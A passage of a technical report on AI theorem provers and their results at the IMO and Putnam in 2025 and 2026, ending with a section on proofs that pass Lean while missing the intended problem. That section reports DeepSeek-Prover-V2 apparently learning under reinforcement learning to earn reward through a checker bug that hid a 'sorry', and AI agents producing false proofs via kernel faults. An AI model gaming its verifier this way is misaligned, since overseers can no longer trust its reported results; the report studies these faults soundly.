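Six problems are a small sample, so ByteDance also tested Seed-Prover on 155 problems from past Olympiads. It proved 121 of them, or 78%. The figures by subject below cover only 154 problems.

| Group | Proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems 1 and 4 (usually easiest) | 47 of 55 | 85% |
| Problems 2 and 5 | 47 of 56 | 84% |
| Problems 3 and 6 (usually hardest) | 27 of 44 | 61% |
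| Algebra | 72 of 85 | 85% |
| Number theory | 42 of 55 | 76% |
| Combinatorics | 7 of 14 | 50% |

On DeepMind's collection, AlphaProof with its largest budget had done about as well as Seed-Prover in number theory, worse in algebra and much worse in combinatorics, where it solved 20%. The size of the combinatorics gap is uncertain because Seed-Prover was tested on only fourteen such problems, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Those fourteen may also be easier than average to state in Lean, since the team took most of its problems from existing collections. On CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, Seed-Prover solved 30, which was three times the previous record but much worse than its results in other subjects.

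Two things bias the 78% figure in opposite directions. The team never used the heavy budget on problems from before 2017, and Seed-Prover could probably have solved more of them with it. But solutions to past Olympiad problems are easy to find online, and the underlying language model may have seen some of them during training.

The results on MiniCTX-v2 reduce the second concern. Its theorems come from real Lean projects, all written after November 2024, and many depend on definitions that a prover has to learn from the surrounding file. Seed-Prover proved 82% of them on the light budget, compared with 44% for OpenAI's o4-mini within eight attempts. Its ability to write Lean therefore extends beyond well-known contest problems. Seed-Prover also solved all but one of the MiniF2F test problems, so that benchmark was no longer much use for comparing systems.

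### Seed-Geometry: a network that never sees the goal

Lean had too little support for Olympiad geometry, so Seed-Geometry works outside it. Like AlphaGeometry 2, it combines a deduction engine with a language model that suggests extra points or other objects when the engine gets stuck.

The notation for problems is based on ruler-and-compass constructions. It has single commands for some useful objects that would otherwise take many steps, such as the point where the two outer common tangents of a pair of circles meet. The team also rewrote the engine of an earlier system, TongGeometry, in C++, which made it about 100 times as fast.

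To train the language model, the program generated more than 230 million different geometry problems in just over a week, guided by statistics from over twenty years of competitions. As in AlphaGeometry 2, the model learned to predict the objects that a proof needed but the problem did not mention. It predicted them from the rest of the diagram alone.

Seed-Geometry's model never received the statement to be proved, in training or when solving a problem, so it could not work backwards from the conclusion as AlphaGeometry 2's model can. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC. The model might propose the midpoint M of BC whether the task was to prove that the angles at B and C are equal or that AM is perpendicular to BC. The engine would derive both facts, and the program would stop when it found the one it had to prove.

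The target does not influence which suggestions the program pursues either. The program uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial constructions, extends each of them, and retains those whose sequence of additions has the highest probability under the model. Only the check on the engine's results depends on the target, which bears on whether such a system is goal-directed. The diagram may still contain hints, because Olympiad problems seldom include a point for no reason.

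Chen, Gu and colleagues found that leaving out the target made both training and solving more manageable. They also tried a value model that estimated how many constructions were still needed, but its large errors could worsen the results of an extensive search. Reap's value estimates had also added little, though they had shortened its proofs. A search that relies on a bad estimate can discard the right construction. With a fast engine, the search can instead test many constructions to find the ones that work.

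The team also found that adding objects one at a time worked much better than writing the whole list at once. ByteDance made the opposite choice for Lean, where the model writes whole proofs. The best step size may depend on what the verifier can do with unfinished work. In geometry, each added point produces a complete new diagram that the engine can quickly analyse.

Seed-Geometry solved 43 of the 50 formal problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2024, one more than AlphaGeometry 2. The problems that only AlphaGeometry 2 solved ask for a value, such as the size of an angle, rather than just a proof. On 39 harder IMO shortlist problems, Seed-Geometry solved 22 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19, but AlphaGeometry 2 has no published results for some of these, so its true total could be higher. ByteDance published the solution to problem 2 of 2025 as a PDF. By the standard that Myers applied to AlphaGeometry,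 it is an informal proof, and the official marking is the better reason to trust it.

### Three provers compared

Chen, Gu and colleagues write that whole-proof models with long reasoning substantially outperform step-by-step provers. Aristotle is good evidence against this as a general rule, since it solved the same five problems in the same month by searching step by step. Achim and colleagues observe that the two approaches had alternated in the lead on other benchmarks for two years. They think it matters more that Aristotle and Seed-Prover both reason in natural language, break a problem into lemmas, and learn from Lean's feedback.

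The table compares the Lean provers as their developers used them at the IMO, without the geometry programs. Human help was similar in all three cases, although in 2024 experts also translated AlphaProof's proofs into ordinary mathematical language (Google DeepMind, 2025).

| | AlphaProof (2024) | Aristotle (2025) | Seed-Prover (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system searches | A tree of proof states, one tactic at a time | A graph of proof states, and many informal proofs with their lemmas | Complete proofs and their revisions; on the heavy budget, also thousands of conjectures |
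| What guides the search | Policy, value estimates and visit counts | Policy, value estimates and visit counts, plus a record of which lemmas it has proved | Lean's errors, summaries of earlier attempts, and scores for proved lemmas |
| Where the goal is represented | In the proof state that the network receives, in the scoring code, and in Lean's final check | In the proof state, the informal plan and the value estimates, and in Lean's final check | In the formal statement in the prompt, in the judgement of which lemmas are relevant, and in Lean's final check |
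| What learns during the attempt | The network's weights, from variants of the problem | The model's weights, from attempts at the problem and its lemmas | No reported change to the weights; the lemma pool grows |
| Time per problem | Minutes to three days in one report, three days in another | Not published | One to three days by the deadline, and about a week for problem 1 |
| Human help | People translated the problems into Lean and the proofs out of it | People translated the problems into Lean | People translated the problems into Lean |
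| Source of proposed answers | A language model | A language model with programming tools | A language model |

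## From gold to perfect scores, 2025 to 2026: natural-language models and proving agents

Two language models matched Aristotle at the 2025 IMO without using Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that their model scored 35 points out of 42 with proofs in ordinary English, written within the contestants' time limit. At the 2026 IMO several systems scored 42, and at least one had no tools. Provers that write Lean also improved over that year, but their developers moved away from AlphaProof's kind of search, which evaluates one tactic at a time.

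### The gold-medal scores of July 2025

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini with a reasoning mode called Deep Think. It worked from the official English problem statements and finished within 4.5 hours per sitting, whereas AlphaProof had needed human translators and up to three days. Google DeepMind quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score and said that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, called the result the first official gold-level grading of an AI system, in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog.

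OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model under the same time limit, without tools or internet access. The company said the model relied on general-purpose techniques and was not specific to the IMO. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls this the most impressive thing about the result. But OpenAI graded its own proofs, and *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that several insiders questioned its gold medal claim for that reason.

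A time limit does not limit the number of processors, and Dolinar acknowledged that the IMO could not validate how much computing the companies had used. Both results therefore show that writing proofs in English was faster than searching for them in Lean, but not that it took less computing.

The contest was also a poor test of which method was better, because it had no problems of intermediate difficulty to separate Aristotle's tree search from the two language models. On a scale that Olympiad coaches use to rate difficulty, Epoch AI puts the five solved problems at 25 or below and the unsolved one at 50. Only two other IMO problems since 2000 have been that hard.

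### The forecasts of 2022

Three years earlier, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published their probabilities that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of a silver or bronze at perhaps 20%, and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at any of those contests at 4%.

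The gold came in the last of the four years. According to a comment under the post, a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's agreement. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability Christiano had, so he gained one bit of credit (log₂ of 16/8) under the scoring rule they had discussed. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit (log₂ of 92/84).

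Christiano's 4% forecast held up. To avoid arguments about which problem was hardest, he had defined it in advance as problem 6, unless that was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The second exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and every leading system failed to solve it.

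Christiano had also said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. He planned a smaller change if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

The discussion under the post shows how people expected a machine to win. One commenter, a jury member for the Romanian Master of Mathematics contest, pointed out that equation solvers could probably handle the geometry. With other special-purpose methods, a dedicated program might then have scored 35 points in 2015 without being able to attempt problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025 the OpenAI model did score 35 without solving problem 6, again a combinatorics problem, but it had no equation solver.

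### Language models that decide when to call Lean

A proving agent is a language model that can call other programs while it works on a proof and chooses when to call them. ByteDance Seed argues that step-by-step provers such as AlphaProof call Lean too often, while whole-proof provers such as the first Seed-Prover call it too rarely. Its newer system, Seed-Prover 1.5, lets the model choose when to call Lean and allows it to submit one lemma at a time.

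The model has three tools. One compiles a lemma in Lean and returns any errors. Another searches Mathlib by meaning, so the model can find a theorem from a description instead of its name. The third runs Python programs for numerical experiments. Access to a general programming language matters for the discussion of risk later in this report.

Suppose the task is to prove that a positive number x plus its reciprocal is at least 2. An attempt might run as follows:

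1. The model uses Python to evaluate x + 1/x at 0.5, 1 and 2. The results are 2.5, 2 and 2.5, which suggests that the minimum is at x = 1.
2. It reasons in English that (x − 1)² is never negative, so x² + 1 ≥ 2x, and that dividing by x gives the result.
3. It searches Mathlib for the fact that squares are never negative and finds the theorem's exact name, `sq_nonneg`.
4. It submits x² + 1 ≥ 2x to Lean as a lemma. Lean accepts the proof, and the program saves it.
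5. It submits the main theorem, which uses the saved lemma.

The order of these steps is not fixed in advance. The model could skip the experiment, or search the library again after an error. An attempt ends when Lean accepts the theorem, or when the model has used 28 tool calls or 64,000 tokens. The model can reuse saved lemmas without writing them out again, which leaves more of that budget for new work.

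ByteDance Seed trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Meanwhile, the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, and the average attempt shrank from 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The reward does not depend on the number of calls, although an attempt that runs out of calls fails. ByteDance Seed attributes these declines to the model learning to avoid trial and error and absorbing some of the facts it used to look up.

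The agent made about ten library searches per attempt on FATE-H, a set of graduate-level algebra problems, compared with one or two on Putnam problems, which rely less on specialised theorems.

### A tree of lemmas instead of tactics

For harder problems, Seed-Prover 1.5 puts the agent inside a larger program with two other language models. The first writes a proof in English. The second, the sketch model, converts it into a Lean outline in which the main theorem follows from several lemmas whose proofs are still "sorry". The agent then tries to prove or disprove each lemma.

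If a lemma turns out to be false, the sketch model revises the outline. If the agent can neither prove nor disprove it, the program treats the lemma as a new problem, with its own English proof and outline. The program repeats this process to a depth of four levels. On PutnamBench, it could then restart once with the lemmas it had already proved, for a total of eight levels.

The result is still a tree with the AND structure described in the first section, because proving the theorem requires proving every lemma in its outline, but each branch is a whole mathematical statement. The agent chooses how to prove each lemma, without a formula like AlphaProof's that weighs value estimates against visit counts to select the next tactic.

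A good outline breaks the problem into lemmas that are true and easier than the original theorem. ByteDance trained the sketch model with the reward

R = 1 if N ≥ 3, F ≥ 0 and Q ≥ 0.7, and R = −1 otherwise

where N is the number of lemmas, F is a score from Lean for the outline's structure, and Q is another language model's rating of its quality. A single false lemma sets Q to −1. The minimum of three lemmas prevents the model from earning the reward by restating the theorem as one lemma. Lean cannot judge whether a lemma is helpful, so this part of the training depends on a language model's opinion, unlike the agent's own reward.

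The new system was much more efficient than the first *Seed-Prover*, which needed its heavy budget for three of the 2025 IMO problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved problem 5 in one hour, problem 3 in five, problem 4 in eight and problem 1 in 16.5, using at most 20 H20-days of computing for each (an H20 is an Nvidia AI chip). ByteDance's separate geometry program solved problem 2 in well under a minute. Together, the two would have solved only problems 2 and 5 within 4.5 hours, for 14 points, compared with the 35 that the natural-language models scored in July.

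Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, or 88%, using about 10 H20-days per problem. The first Seed-Prover had solved half of them using 18 H20-days per problem, and AlphaProof had solved 56% using about 500 TPU-days per problem. H20s and TPUs are different chips, so the comparison with AlphaProof is only approximate, but a fifty-fold difference is too large for the hardware alone to explain. On FATE-X, a set of 100 problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 33.

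### AxiomProver at the Putnam

Two of these agents attempted the twelve new problems of the Putnam exam of 6 December 2025. Axiom Math, a start-up, received the problems for each half of the exam from an official proctor after that half began. Its system, AxiomProver, solved eight in Lean before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven within nine hours.

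Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes the system as an ensemble of agents and gives the time, tokens and proof length for every problem. The table shows seven of the problems, with ByteDance's times for comparison.

| Problem | AxiomProver: time | Tokens | Lines of Lean | Solved during the exam | Seed-Prover 1.5: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 43 minutes | 2.9 million | 340 | Yes | 30 minutes |
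| A4 | 107 minutes | 8 million | 960 | Yes | 4 hours |
| B1 | 270 minutes | 7 million | 1,386 | Yes | 9 hours |
| B4 | 112 minutes | 0.25 million | 1,061 | No | 2 hours |
| A6 | 259 minutes | 16 million | 588 | No | 4 hours |
| B6 | 494 minutes | 21 million | 1,019 | No | 3 hours |
| A5 | 518 minutes | 9.1 million | 2,054 | No | Unsolved |

The times need some caution. Each half of the Putnam lasts three hours, but the list gives 270 minutes for B1, which AxiomProver solved during the exam. Its times may therefore add together the work of agents that ran in parallel. ByteDance's times depend on how many chips it used at once. A problem that used its full allowance of 40 H20-days in nine hours would have occupied about 107 H20 chips.

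The length of a proof is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. The proof of A6 took 16 million tokens and is 588 lines long, while the proof of B4 took a quarter of a million tokens and is 1,061 lines long. The proof of A5 is the longest, although its main idea is simple. The problem is to find which pattern of rises and falls occurs in the most arrangements of the numbers from 1 to n. For n = 3, "rise, fall" occurs twice (1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1) and "rise, rise" only once. The human and machine proofs both cut each arrangement at its largest or smallest number and treat the two pieces separately. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) says that a person can sketch this in a couple of paragraphs, while Lean requires every special case to be spelled out.

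AxiomProver's solution to A4 shows more invention. The problem asks for the smallest k such that 2,025 matrices of size k × k can stand in a ring, with each one commuting with its two neighbours and with no others. (Two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA.) Axiom's mathematicians had guessed that the answer was 3, but found constructions only for rings of up to ten matrices. The program used projections onto unit vectors in three-dimensional space. If P and Q project onto the unit vectors u and v, then

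PQ = (u · v) u vᵀ and QP = (u · v) v uᵀ

These are equal only if u and v are perpendicular or lie along the same line. The problem then becomes finding 2,025 directions in space such that only neighbours in the ring are perpendicular. Most of the Lean proof shows that such a ring exists.

AxiomProver solved B1, a problem about coloured points and the centres of circles, without a geometry engine. AlphaProof, Aristotle and the first Seed-Prover had all relied on one at the IMO. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion among Lean users, Zhao (2026) suspected that the program had used coordinates. Joseph Myers took success in geometry without a special engine as some evidence that a prover's methods are general. He thought this mattered because much of mathematics has little coverage in Mathlib, and nobody will build an engine for every branch. Myers also wanted many independent attempts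 at each problem, since one solution does not show how often a system finds it.

A month later, specialised training no longer seemed necessary either. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) announced an open-source agent that had solved all twelve problems in Lean using the general models Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. Its developers had supplied the tools and instructions but had not trained a prover. Solutions were public by then, so the result is weaker evidence than one obtained on the day.

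### Perfect scores in Shanghai

Only seven contestants at the 2026 IMO scored a perfect 42. Within a week of the exams, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote, which runs the social network Xiaohongshu, said that their AI systems had done the same. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP story, also reports a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Das gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42.

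Anthropic ran its own tests and reports the results in the system card for Claude Opus 5. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, also ran its own tests and compares eight models in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026).

| System | Score | Who marked it | Time or cost | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote | Within the organisers' time limit; cost not reported | Not reported |
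| Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | 42 in Das's test | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | Three AI models, and human experts for one solution per problem | Up to 256,000 tokens per solution | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 42 in Cline's test | AI models | $3.23 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 41 in Cline's test | AI models | $17.20 | No |
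| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 42 in Das's test, 35 in Cline's | Not reported for Das; AI models for Cline | $5.13 in Cline's test | No in Cline's test |

*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits RedNote with the first perfect score, but Huawei announced its own in the same week. RedNote itself makes the narrower claim that no large language model had previously earned full marks under the IMO's official judging. By that standard RedNote has the stronger case, since AFP's story mentions official marking only for RedNote's system, although that information comes from RedNote. The company also says that it allowed no human intervention, and that the organisers released the problems to AI developers only after the contestants had finished.

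RedNote achieved its perfect score with a program built around a branch of its language model (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). The program generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. RedNote released a different version of the model in August, and van Weelie criticises reports that credit that version with the perfect score.

Claude Opus 5's result is the clearest evidence that such a program was unnecessary. Anthropic gave the model each problem and told it to write a rigorous proof, without tools or a surrounding program. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and all 24 were accepted by the three AI judges, two of Anthropic's own models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human experts then gave the first solution to each problem 7 out of 7. According to Anthropic, the model's training data ends in May 2026, two months before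 the contest, so the model could not have learned the solutions.

One of the 24 attempts reached the limit of 256,000 tokens, so Anthropic ran it again with the model set to think less. That limit is far below the millions of tokens that AxiomProver used on most Putnam problems. Part of the difference is that AxiomProver had to write everything out in Lean, and part may be that the problems were different.

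Kimi K3 scored seven points lower in Cline's test than in Das's, which shows how much a score can depend on how the test is run. Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, and the prices exclude the other attempts. AI models graded the proofs without being told which system had written them, and they could consult reference solutions, some of them in Lean.

The cheapest gold-medal score in Cline's test came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download. It scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, for 12 cents. It solved only three problems completely and reached gold through nine points of partial credit on the others.

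### What Lean is for at the end of 2026

Once language models could write correct Olympiad proofs in English, ByteDance Seed argued that proving theorems in Lean was still worthwhile, partly because Lean gives a model reliable feedback to learn from. During training, Lean rejects wrong proofs that a human or AI judge might mistakenly reward. The other reason is that Lean gives readers confidence in the finished proof, which has become more important as AI systems have moved to research.

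Experienced markers at the Olympiad can check a proof against known solutions, but a new theorem has none, and a reader may need weeks to check a long argument. In August 2026 OpenAI released proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, on problems where the main result had seen no progress for at least ten years. Willison (2026) notes that the release included Lean versions, and that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

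A larger release followed on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This time the company published statistics on how many problems it had attempted, the kind of disclosure Myers had asked Harmonic for in 2025. It supplied Lean versions of many but not all of the proofs, and promised to add more as it obtained them.

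Those proofs, at least, could be found and published without a Lean version. AlphaProof worked in the opposite order, since it could not find a proof without running its tactics in Lean. Until a Lean version exists, readers have to check the argument by hand.

AxiomProver still works in Lean from the start. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and proves it. By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers based on its proofs. People wrote the papers, because a file that Lean accepts does not show a mathematician why the theorem is true.

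### Does explicit search still help?

Tree search may still be useful, even though models have earned perfect scores without it. Search cannot raise the score on problems that a model already solves at every attempt, as Claude Opus 5 did in Shanghai. On harder problems, the evidence suggests that search still helps, but developers have mostly compared systems that also differ in several other ways.

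ByteDance's results on PutnamBench illustrate the difficulty. The agent alone solved 359 problems with eight attempts of eight rounds each, which comes to at most about 4 million tokens per problem. The full program solved 580, but it had a tree of lemmas, an English proof to work from and probably far more computing. Any of these three could account for the extra 221 problems.

Within the full program, the number of solved problems grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing budget, so each doubling added about the same number. Most solutions came in the first few hours, but a few took as long as 53. More search therefore kept helping, with diminishing returns. The same computing might have helped as much if ByteDance had used it for longer reasoning or more independent attempts.

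Comparisons between generations are no more conclusive. Seed-Prover 1.5 beat its predecessor with about half the compute, but its model had also received more training. The first Seed-Prover's gains from revision suggest that Lean's feedback is useful, but an agent can use that feedback without a tree. The experiment on Reap isolated the learned value estimates, which are one part of the search, but not the tree itself.

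A fair test would give one model the same amount of compute for a single long attempt, for many independent attempts and for a tree of lemmas. That amount would have to include the compute used to run Lean, which was considerable for Aristotle. The IMO is no longer hard enough for such a test. FATE-X would be more informative, because two thirds of its problems were still too hard for Seed-Prover 1.5.

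## Proofs that pass the checker and miss the intended problem

Lean can accept a proof that doesn't solve the problem the prover's users had in mind. Sometimes the formal statement differs from the intended one, so the prover correctly proves the wrong theorem. In other cases, a bug in the checking software lets it accept a wrong proof. Both happened in 2025 and 2026. Aristotle proved an easier version of an Erdős problem than the one that interested mathematicians, and a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two separate checkers.

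### Statements that mean something else

Lean's conventions make mistranslation easy. Its arithmetic always returns an answer, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. The statement "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, where setting n = 0 gives 1 = 0.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five collections of Lean problems used to score provers. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collection separately, and got 4,833 warnings. The software could certify 398 of these as faults, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of the certified faults were in ProverBench, where 199 problems relied on an axiom or a "sorry" that a prover might cite instead of proving anything. FormalMath, the largest collection,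 had 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems. The true number of bad translations is probably higher, since an automatic check cannot determine whether a well-formed statement matches the English.

A faulty statement can make a prover look better or worse than it is.

| Formal statement | What a strong prover can do | Effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| False | Disprove it | Lowers it, if only proofs count |
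| Has contradictory assumptions | Prove it from the contradiction | Raises it |
| Weaker than the intended problem | Prove the weaker claim | Raises it |

One problem in CombiBench had contradictory assumptions. It concerned the smallest period of a sequence, and the formal version assumed that no smaller number was also a period. But it is easy to prove in Lean that some smaller number is a period (presumably zero, since every sequence repeats after zero steps). No sequence could satisfy the assumptions, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

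Some problems are already wrong in English. In one ProverBench problem, the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy are supposed to satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The equation can be rewritten as u² − 3x² = 1, so x and u should be swapped. For example, the solution x = 1, y = 4 gives u = 2, so u + x√3 = 2 + √3. The Lean version has the same mistake and also omits the definition of u.

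To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. The provers' scores fell on the corrected version of ProofNet, which replaces some statements that were too weak. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a plausible total score is no evidence that the individual problems are sound.

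### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. The problem starts with several whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

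The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, each base supplies a 1, and the proof is short. By Brown's criterion, a standard result, every positive integer can be made from the list of all the powers in increasing order if each number on the list is at most one more than the sum of those before it. For any number x on the list, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so the criterion is met.

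Without the 1s, the total falls short by the number of bases and the argument fails. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 can no longer make 6, which was 4 + 1 + 1 when 1s were allowed. This version also needs the assumption that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases, because if they were all even, every sum would be even.

Aristotle proved the easier version of Erdős problem 124, the one with the 1s. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users started by Nguyễn (2025). The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and Bloom said that Aristotle's proof appeared to prove nothing about it. Erdős posed the easier version on his own in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom thought it was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought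 seriously about it before.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalization that Aristotle exploited. But by Bloom's account, the Lean statement correctly formalized a question Erdős had asked. If there was a mistake, Erdős made it in 1997. Bloom considered this possible, but noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution either, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. "Exploited" is also misleading, since Aristotle proved the only formal statement it was given and had no harder version to avoid.

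The announcement therefore needed two checks that Lean could not perform: whether the Lean statement matched Erdős's idea, and whether the literature already contained a solution. Kevin Buzzard listed both in the same discussion before Bloom replied. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* could describe a result from January 2026 as the first of its kind, presumably because the easy version was not highly regarded.

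### When finding the fault is the useful part

The same behaviour was useful when Aristotle disproved four exercises in the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook, because each counterexample showed what needed repair. *Aristotle* reports that the system also proved two exercises without using one of the given assumptions. An unused assumption may be harmless, but it can also mean that the problem as written differs from the one intended.

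Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention similar mistakes in two other Erdős problems. Problem 56 was missing an assumption, and problem 480 had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

An error in formalizing a problem is easier to notice when it makes the statement false, because a counterexample contradicts what people expected. If the error makes the statement too weak, people get the proof they were hoping for. The most obvious warning sign is a proof that seems too short for the problem, but only someone who knows how hard the problem should be can notice this.

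### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a fault in Lean's front end

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. It writes whole proofs and comes in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that, during reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they report that the small model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one could not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. They link this to an unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, which was absent from the large model's proofs.

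Lean users began to doubt the technique within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion started by Jiang (2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that the two example proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove only trivial facts. Marco Dos Santos ran one of the proofs through another checking program, which reported that the proof contained a "sorry".

A few days later, Jason Rute explained that both proofs used a tactic that searches for a way to finish a goal and leaves a "sorry" if it finds none. Lean normally warns the user about a "sorry", but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, a particular combination of steps suppressed the warning, and Lean also failed to record the theorem or send it to the kernel. The program DeepSeek used for checking therefore received no error and counted the proofs as correct. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counts at least three such proofs,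 two for PutnamBench and one for miniF2F.

The fault was in Lean's front end, the part that reads a user's file and prepares it for the kernel. Rute at first called it a soundness bug, but the mathematician Patrick Massot said that term should be reserved for bugs in the kernel. A better kernel would not have helped, because these proofs never reached it. Lean's developers had already fixed the fault in newer versions, though Rute did not know whether anyone had been aware of it.

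Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause because it gave the same reward to a real proof and to an invalid one that passed the check. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had earlier learned to imitate proofs that Lean accepted, which could also have spread the pattern. Ren and colleagues don't compare how often the pattern appeared before and after reinforcement learning. The evidence points more strongly to a faulty check during training than to any one training method.

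The effect on the reported scores was probably small. Rute expected the miniF2F result to change by one problem. The 13 extra Putnam solutions were more doubtful because the small model often used the suspicious technique, but the large model's 49 solutions did not depend on them.

The fault persisted after it was repaired because researchers kept using the old version of Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports another case from August 2026, in which the small DeepSeek model attempted a problem from the 1997 Putnam. The model's proof had a base case and an inductive step, but the inductive step was empty.

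### False proofs in the summer of 2026

Several of the faults reported in 2026 were in the kernel itself. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it. Lean's developers considered this a limited threat because such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted.

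Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The file contained no "sorry" and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the independent kernel written in Rust.

According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof was built to pass both Lean's kernel and Nanoda by exploiting two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel omitted a check on one kind of type definition. Ordinary files could not trigger this fault because the front end made the missing check, but a program could send a definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda did make that check, but the version that accepted the proof had a different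 fault, which its developer had fixed about a week before anyone reported Lean's.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a repair within an hour. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that both faults were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

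According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an OpenAI agent wrote two different proofs of a contradiction using one of the three kernel faults that Lean's developers repaired in September. In the same month, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked as checked. The cause was an error in a basic function for handling text, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The kernel was not at fault, as Trail of Bits explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

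*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from that summer that formal proof only moves the problem of trust, since a reader now has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. It rightly criticises Lean's home page for promising that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", but it treats every remaining source of error as equally serious. A false theorem needed two separate faults to pass both kernels, and updating either program was enough to expose it. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, takes a calmer view, noting that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

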